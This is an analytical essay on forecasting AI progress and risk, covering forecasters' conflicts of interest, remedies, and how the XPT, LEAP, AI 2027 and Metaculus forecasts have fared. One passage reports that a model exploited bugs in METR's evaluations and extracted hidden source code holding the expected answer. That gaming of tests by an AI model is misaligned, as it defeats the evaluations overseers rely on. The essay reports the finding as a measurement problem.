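A developer could also improve its ranking by entering many versions and advertising the best one. Suppose it enters ten equally good versions in ForecastBench, and luck typically moves each version's index by a point, independently of the others. The highest will look about 1.5 points better than it is. In July 2026, a gain of that size would have been more than enough to put an AI system ahead of the superforecasters. This calculation is not evidence that any company has done this. Organisers could prevent it by making each company name its main entry in advance.

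### Companies that sell forecasts and funders that pay for them

Forecasting companies often comment on each other's work. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, questions whether AI has reached parity, and the head of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, criticises prediction markets. Readers should know about these commercial interests, but they do not make either critic wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, accepts Good Judgment's point about the age of its human baseline.

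Companies also publish findings that do not help their sales. FutureSearch, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 forecast better without its scaffold. De Neufville likewise played down the Metaculus Cup successes of bots such as Preseen's. These statements are more persuasive because they go against the speaker's interest, but a company can concede a small point and still exaggerate a larger one. Outside analyses such as *The Copier Line* are more useful because other people can check the calculations.

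Exchanges earn money from trading and benefit when journalists and officials treat their prices as reliable. Macey and Enriques cite an estimate that about a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume was wash trading, in which traders in effect trade with themselves. This may earn them rewards for being active. Wash trading doesn't necessarily change the price, but it can make a contract look much more closely watched than it is.

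Funders have less direct interests. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on catastrophic risks from AI, gave $1.07 million for an AI panel. A funder with a view on AI risk could influence a panel without asking anyone to change an answer. It could pay for questions about disasters but not about medical benefits, favour researchers who share its concerns, or decline to renew a grant after an unremarkable result. A technology company that funded a panel could use the same methods to play down the risks.

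Published results give no clear sign that funders' preferences have influenced them. The XPT published superforecasters' estimates alongside those of the more pessimistic experts. LEAP's report at first presented a predicted share of votes as the probability of rapid AI progress, but the complexity of the question explains that mistake at least as well as a funder's preferences would. A better test would be for two funders with opposing views to each pay a separately recruited panel to answer the same questions, and then compare the results.

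### Advocates on the panel and officials with a preference

Expert panels need people who understand AI policy, many of whom campaign for particular policies or work for companies that would have to follow those policies. An advocate might exaggerate a risk to encourage regulation, while an employee with company shares might understate it.

Paying panellists for accuracy does little to stop them from exaggerating a risk to influence policy. Suppose a panellist believes a disaster has a 5% chance but says 15%. Under the Brier score, this worsens her expected score by (0.15 − 0.05)², or 0.01. If the panel pays $100 for each full point of Brier score, the exaggeration costs her $1 on average. She may accept that loss if she thinks the higher forecast could help pass a law she has supported for years.

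Using the median limits the effect of exaggerated forecasts. If 10% of the panel exaggerate, the median moves only to the 56th percentile of the honest answers. If 30% exaggerate, it moves to the 71st. An average is easier to distort. If nine panellists say 5% and one says 50%, the average is 9.5%, but the median is still 5%. The median offers little protection, though, if most of the panel share an interest, as they might if a government consulted only AI companies.

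Officials can influence a forecast by choosing the question. A minister who opposes new rules might ask for the chance that AI kills a million people this year, while one who favours them might ask for the chance of any serious accident in ten years. Both could receive honest, accurate forecasts that support what they already wanted to do. Well-documented examples involving AI forecasts are hard to find, partly because the public rarely sees the questions officials decided not to ask.

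Officials can also choose which forecast to quote. For example, Bright Line Watch's forecasts of whether a US official would direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order ranged from 11%, from an AI system, to 45%, from the Metaculus community. A government that wanted to reassure the public could accurately quote the AI system, and its opponents could just as accurately quote Metaculus.

### Which remedies would help

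Disclosure takes little effort and should be routine. Forecasters could list their employer, investments, relevant bets and policy work, and organisers could publish results with and without people who have a direct stake. If removing AI company employees changes a panel's median from 5% to 12%, an official should ask why. The difference may come from self-interest or from the employees' knowledge of how the systems work, and disclosure alone cannot show which.

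Trading bans are a better remedy for insiders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading*, a law firm's guide for employers, recommends banning employees from betting on contracts connected to their company or work. It also suggests periods when nobody may trade, disclosure of betting accounts for staff in sensitive jobs, and regular written confirmation of compliance. An AI company could extend these rules to contracts on its rivals, because news of its own releases may affect those contracts too.

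Exchanges have introduced their own restrictions. Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, reports that Kalshi began blocking politicians and athletes from some relevant markets in March 2026. Polymarket banned trades based on stolen information or illegal tips, and trades on outcomes that the trader can influence. These rules are harder to enforce when traders can open new accounts under false names or tell a friend what to buy. A bill in Congress, H.R. 7004, would restrict trading by federal officials with inside information. The bill could cover an official who knows the government is about to restrict an AI model, but it would not cover an engineer at the model's developer.

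A ban on insider betting would remove any information those bets would have added to the market price. But a regulator that needs to know about a dangerous test result would do better to require the company to report it, and to protect employees who report it if the company doesn't. The regulator would then get the evidence itself, probably earlier, and wouldn't have to guess why a price moved from 10% to 20%.

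Choosing questions at random can help when the aim is to compare forecasters. Metaculus chose most of its Pros' questions this way, which makes it hard for a bot maker to favour topics that suit its system. Random selection works less well for policy, because a regulator deciding whether to allow a particular model cannot pick questions at random. In that case, people on both sides of the dispute could agree on the questions and thresholds before seeing any forecasts. They should also fix the list at that point so that nobody can quietly drop a question after an inconvenient answer.

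Whoever settles a question should have no financial or reputational stake in the result, and should not see the forecasts before deciding. This is difficult to arrange for AI incidents, because the company involved often has most of the evidence. If a question resolves "yes" only when the company admits an incident, the company can secure a "no" by keeping quiet. A government investigator with access to the company's records would be a better source. If there is no such investigator, the question should allow "unknown" as an outcome.

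Publishing every forecast is the best protection against selective quotation. A ministry could publish its questions when it commissions the forecasts, and later release all the answers with their dates. It would have to delay any that revealed a security weakness or an unannounced decision. A member of parliament could then see that a minister who quoted 11% had also received a forecast of 45%, and ask why the minister had left it out.

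## The record of forecasts about AI progress and timelines

Outsiders can check published, dated forecasts against events, and several large sets of forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. Most of the forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and coding. Company leaders and some enthusiasts expected faster progress than occurred.

### The first 38 outcomes of the XPT

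The XPT's participants made their forecasts in 2022, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of these concerned AI performance on tests: MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; QuALITY, a reading test with long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group of participants had assigned to the actual outcomes.

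| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even good forecasters give low probabilities to some things that happen, so one such result would mean little, but here all four errors were in the same direction. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. This ratio overstates the experts' advantage, because anyone who misjudged how quickly language models would improve was likely to be wrong about several tests.

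The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The XPT therefore does not support a general rule that forecasters underestimate new technology or that officials should trust specialists over generalists.

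Over all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical individual did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the program. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suits this method. On such questions, a ministry could have done as well as a typical superforecaster by extending past trends.

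### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped the early results would show whose views on the distant risks deserved more trust, but participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of those risks.

With about 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero has a margin of error of roughly 0.15. That rules out a strong link between participants' accuracy on these questions and how high they estimated the risk. Neither people who are very worried about AI nor sceptics can therefore claim to be the better forecasters on this evidence.

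It does not show that both sides are equally likely to be right about 2100. A score on 38 questions depends partly on luck, which makes weak relationships hard to detect. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.14. Only four of the questions were about AI's results on tests, so a participant could rank near the top by making good forecasts about hydrogen and nuclear weapons.

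Other XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A "yes" would be strong evidence that the experts had understood AI better, but a "no" would hardly distinguish between the two groups, since both thought it likely.

### How LEAP's forecasts are turning out

LEAP's panellists began forecasting in mid-2025, when AI's recent progress was already well known, but they still underestimated the progress that followed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several of the panel's forecasts, including his own, with events up to October 2026.

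| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% by early 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3.0 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
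| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

On FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast.

Experts underestimated AI progress on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, but by less than the percentages suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems. Each problem was therefore worth almost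 seven percentage points, and the 14% forecast amounted to about two problems. When the panel answered, the leading models had each solved one problem, though not always the same one, and had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the median forecast for 2026.

The question about 80% success uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The "80% time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 80%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a three-hour horizon may take much less than three hours to finish a task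 that takes people three hours.

The May 2026 result came from a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Later models are harder to measure. METR warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite contained too few long tasks. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) concluded that the result depended heavily on how it treated such cheating. Forecasters can hardly be expected to predict how METR will treat cheating, but that decision could determine how the question resolves.

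METR has since added longer tasks. The title of its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to The Information's account of the results, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months. This is presumably the 50% horizon, so it cannot settle LEAP's question. But METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of 2026, four times the panel's medians. Todd thought in October that his own forecast of six hours was on track. Either figure would mean that the panel's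 medians were too low.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Todd writes that AI also seems to have solved another of the problems in September, although formal validation could take several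 years.

The experts' reasons are more informative than this outcome, which does not by itself prove that they were careless. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution was about 9% by the end of 2027 and about 19% by the end of 2030, which almost exactly matches the experts' medians. Whether or not the experts did this calculation, their forecasts for the next five years amounted to assuming that AI would make little difference to how fast people solve such problems.

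A quarter of the experts did much better, giving AI at least a 50% chance by 2030. They often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The head of Google DeepMind had more to gain from optimism, but his date was only a few months too early. Another project reached a solution first.

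Forecasters outside LEAP missed this too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

The exact wording of a question still matters. Some of LEAP's panellists lowered their forecasts because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. A similar question from Metaculus (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof may never satisfy this question, because Alpöge guided the early approach. An official who wanted to know when AI would transform mathematics could therefore find the question still open years after the transformation.

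### Forecasts that came closer

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most of the median forecasts for technical tests were close to the actual results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
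| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were an unusual group, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They also had new information, because OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

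Even so, they forecast 40% for the end of 2025, which was higher than Todd's 32% for a year later, and most of LEAP's panel thought Todd's forecast was too high. So only some groups tend to underestimate AI. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. In the XPT, too, people's views of the distant future were a poor guide to their near-term accuracy.

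In Epoch AI's view, the most striking error was in the revenue forecasts. The survey question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, so with the right starting figure they might have forecast up to $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. The outdated starting figure, which an organiser could easily have corrected, explains part of the error.

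Most forecasters also expected that AI would not have had a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd confirms that it has not. They deserve some credit for not assuming that better test results would quickly transform the economy. But a simple rule would also have predicted no large change, and the result does not show that they could predict when one would begin.

### AI 2027 and the company leaders

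The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over most AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared its pace with that of real events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. On their scale, 100% means that events were on schedule, and 50% that they were moving half as fast.

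"Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions" estimated that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and later data raised this to about 75%. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted, with the best model reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's 2027 events would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

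The grade depends on how it is calculated. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories, which gave a lower grade. Their forecast of METR's time horizon was almost exactly right (104%) when measured against the curve their model should have produced, but scored only 66% against the curve they published by mistake. The scenario also showed what they thought was the most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so some of the shortfall was to be expected.

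Their later forecasts moved back towards the scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would value more than all their human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change is a judgement about one product, and other forecasters could reasonably reject it.

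In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of this acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, which puts events five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. All the forecasters involved now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. METR's single estimate has had a large influence on these forecasts despite its wide range. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the underlying study as heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

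Company leaders have a worse record when their predictions are graded as right or wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, and only the one about an olympiad gold medal came true. The others include predictions by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code that year. The list is tiny, and it selects attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely to fail.

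Todd judges the leaders more kindly. He suggests that if they say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. Under strict scoring, a prediction that came true three months late would count as wrong, but it may have been more useful to a government than a cautious forecast that was wrong by 20 years. But the rule was devised after the events it describes, and nobody has tested it on new predictions.

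### Dates for AGI

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but researchers can track how they change. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median, on the same assumption, was 2047. Metaculus's October 2025 dates of 2027 and 2033 use different definitions, so it is better to compare each source with its own earlier forecasts.

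The dates forecast on Metaculus have moved much closer since 2020. In a March 2025 review for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Todd noted that the site's average estimate had fallen in four years from about 50 years away to about five. That put the date around 2030, so the median of 2033 a few months later was a move in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also moved to later dates in 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026.

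LEAP has asked its AGI question only once. It has repeated a question about AI's overall impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the average expert's expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap between the groups narrowed because the superforecasters' average rose more. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% raised their forecast by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

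### Bias or new information?

If forecasts keep moving in the same direction, people often suspect, with good reason, that the forecasters are biased. A forecaster who says 20% today should not expect to say 30% next month, because she could say 30% now. Her current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts she might make later, weighted by how likely each is. For instance, 20% is reasonable if she sees a 10% chance of news that would raise it to 65% and a 90% chance that it will drift down to 15%. She may well be surprised once, but a long series of increases suggests that she is reacting too slowly.

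The predicted date for AGI can move later even when a forecaster's opinion has not changed. Suppose someone gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. The median date is then always about 23 years away, so it moves one year later with each year that passes without AGI. A forecaster whose date stays at 2050 for five years has become more confident that AGI is close. The shift to earlier dates on Metaculus is therefore a larger change of opinion than it looks.

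Some of that change was clearly a response to news. In 2020, nobody had seen a chatbot pass professional exams, so it would be unfair to call everyone biased for not expecting it.

The case for bias is stronger where forecasters already had the relevant data. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Eight months later, LEAP's median expert expected the 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about 210 days. That matched the historical rate, even though the faster recent rate was already public. The forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems also matched a long-run historical rate.

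Small differences in the assumed doubling time produce large differences in the forecast within a year. Starting from a five-hour horizon, a doubling time of 210 days gives about 17 hours after a year, 135 days gives 33 hours, and 3.6 months gives 50. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes choosing between slower and faster trends for a forecast made in January 2026. The long-run trend suggested a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who works at METR, raised this to 24 because the recent trend might be faster. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Todd says he too had often forecast halfway between the slow and fast trends.

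Forecasting a rate halfway between the old and the faster one is a sensible hedge if an acceleration may be temporary, and sometimes the hoped-for jump does not come. The same August 2025 review records that there had been good arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by then, but that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. One hedge that turns out too low is weak evidence of bias, though repeating it after the faster rate has continued for two years is harder to defend.

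### AI systems on the same questions

AI forecasters might rely less on old trends than people do, but there seem to be no published scores for them on the XPT's or LEAP's questions about AI progress. The XPT's resolved questions are now a poor test because current models learned the results in training. For a fair comparison, AI systems would need to answer LEAP's open questions on the same dates as the panel and with the same background information.

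The little evidence available is discouraging. Alexander reported a forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. That forecast came from both AI systems and humans, so combining the two would not have fixed the error.

### Can forecasts that are too slow be corrected?

The statistical adjustment that developers apply to bots could in principle also be applied to forecasts about AI progress. An analyst would add a constant to the log-odds of every forecast, choosing the constant that best fits past results. The XPT's four questions about AI can't be used to estimate this constant because all four events happened, so the best-fitting constant is infinitely large and would turn every forecast into 100%. A usable estimate needs many questions, including some where AI did not reach the milestone, and the organisers would have to choose them before knowing the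 answers.

A simpler remedy is to show forecasters the recent trend and ask those who depart from it to explain why. This is promising for test scores that people measure often, since extending a trend did at least as well as individual forecasters in the XPT. Extending the trend would also have brought LEAP's forecast of the time horizon much closer to the actual result.

Forecasters who try to correct for past errors now sometimes overcorrect. In March 2026, Cotra raised the forecast for the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100. METR's November figure was about 40 hours, or a working week, which was far above the first forecast but well below the second. Todd forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 and now thinks this may be too high. A fixed correction would get worse as forecasters learned, because it would keep adjusting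 for an error they had stopped making.

Trends in test results can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing the length of task that AI could complete from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier acceleration may reflect which tasks models were then passing. That cannot explain the continued fast growth at task lengths of many hours, where longer tasks are steadily harder.

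The larger doubt is whether progress on tests carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR's time horizon measure with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates that the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Critics have replied that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which would make AI look worse than it is. But other evidence also suggests a gap between tests and work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

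Moving the AGI dates forward by the same factor as the forecasts of test scores would be a mistake, because under LEAP's definition the AGI date depends on the desk jobs that are hardest to automate. Progress on METR's measure has been about twice as fast as LEAP's panel implied, and halving the 24 years from 2026 to the experts' AGI date would move it from 2050 to 2038. But the experts may have underestimated progress in mathematics and still be right about when the last few occupations can be automated, or even have predicted it too early.

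Correcting a forecast is more defensible when it concerns a measured ability. LEAP's median expert expected an AI that could complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2028. If the recent trend continues from the May 2026 result, AI will reach eight hours in autumn 2026. A regulator who wanted a safeguard in place before AI could complete such tasks should also have prepared for autumn 2026, and could have seen that from the trend alone.

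## Forecasts of AI incidents and catastrophes

Forecasts of harm are harder to check than forecasts of AI progress. The worst events are too rare for forecasters to build a track record, and companies sometimes disclose smaller incidents months late. The most detailed recent forecasts come from LEAP's ninth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

### What LEAP's panellists expect

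The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. In the XPT, which asked about much larger disasters, superforecasters gave far lower probabilities for AI than experts did. Experts and superforecasters may therefore disagree more about how bad the worst AI accident could be than about whether AI will cause serious accidents.

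Both groups said that if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance it will come by 2035. Multiplying the 25% by each group's probability that the event happens (62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters) gives a chance by 2031 of about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, because the panellist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panellists give overall chances of 90%, 62% and 20%, and say that 10%, 25% and 60% of that chance falls before the end of 2031. Their probabilities for the period to the end of 2031 are 9%, 15.5% and 12%, with a median of 12%, but multiplying the two medians (62% and 25%) gives 15.5%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median.

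The experts' median forecasts imply an annual risk of between 3% and 5% from now until 2050. That is surprisingly steady, given that most of them expect AI to become much more capable. They may think that safeguards will improve at about the same pace, or they may not have worked out what their answers imply for each year.

The institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists answered for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

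| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

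The institute describes the difference in catastrophic risk between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which matches the forecasts for 2050 and 2100. The ratio for 2030 is more than twelvefold, though forecasts as low as 0.08% are especially sensitive to how people enter small numbers. In the XPT, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 was 12% among experts and about 2% among superforecasters. The median forecast among LEAP's experts varies across nearly the same range when only the scenario changes, so some of the disagreement between the XPT's experts and superforecasters may have been about how fast AI would progress.

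The cybercrime forecasts look low against the recent trend. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. At that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast for rapid progress, though experts gave a 25% chance of $93 billion or more in that scenario. Growth could slow for reasons unrelated to AI, but panellists who expected rapid progress to help criminals still forecast slower growth than in the past three years.

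Separate estimates for a list of AI risks are not enough to calculate the overall risk of a catastrophe. According to Axios, the experts in Noetel's study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI-enabled cyberattack could count under both dangerous capabilities and misuse. If all the risks came from the same few events, the overall chance could be close to 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. An official who wants the overall risk therefore has to ask for it directly.

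### Why faster progress may not cause the whole gap

Forecasters put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. These are conditional forecasts, and rapid progress would probably come with other changes that affect the risk, so they don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the great powers enter an intense rivalry over AI, and that rapid progress has an 80% chance with the rivalry and a 20% chance without it. Suppose also that the rivalry raises the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 8%, and that the speed of progress has no effect on that risk. A forecaster who learns that progress was rapid should now think the rivalry 80% likely, so her risk estimate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 1%, or 6.6%. If progress was slow, it is 2.4%. Her estimate is nearly three times as high with rapid progress, but slowing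 AI without ending the rivalry would not reduce the risk.

The gap between the scenarios could instead understate the danger of rapid progress, if such progress is more likely when safety problems turn out to be easy. Panellists did give a causal reason for their answers, saying that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. The institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the added risk.

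The cybercrime forecasts may show this problem. The scenarios differ in what AI can do by 2030, but the experts' forecasts of losses in 2026 already differ by $6 billion between scenarios, even though the year was almost half over when they answered. Faster progress in the remaining months could explain only part of that gap. Some panellists may have reasoned that rapid progress by 2030 would mean criminals were already getting more from AI than the statistics show. That inference is sensible, but any part of the gap that comes from it reflects beliefs about the present rather than an effect of future progress.

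### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Suppose 300 different AI accidents each have a 1% chance of happening next year. One forecaster gives each a 1% chance, and another gives each 0.1%. A regulator relying on the second forecaster would expect 0.3 accidents instead of three. Yet the two forecasters' expected Brier scores differ by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. Metaculus improved the Brier score of its bots' yes-or-no forecasts by about 200 times that much by recalibrating them.

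*The problem with the Brier score* argues against relying on this measure, using the example of an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%, even though it rules the event out. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

The table compares the two scores for the 300 accidents. A positive number means the forecaster who correctly said 1% did better on average.

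| Accidents that happen | Chance of this | Lead in Brier score | Lead in log score × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −0.00010 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 15% | −0.00004 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 22% | +0.00002 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 23% | +0.00008 | +1.4 |
| 6 | 5% | +0.00026 | +3.7 |

In about one year in five, there will be no more than one accident, and the forecaster who understated the risk tenfold will win under both scores. The log score's advantage appears in larger samples. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between these forecasters would require roughly 2,100 questions with the log score and about 3,800 with the Brier score. Both figures assume that the accidents are unrelated. If one faulty model could cause several accidents, more questions would be needed.

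The log score also depends heavily on the few accidents that happen. Each one adds about 230 points to the better forecaster's lead, which is expected to total about 420 points over all 300 questions. A judge who makes one mistake about whether an accident occurred can therefore change the comparison considerably.

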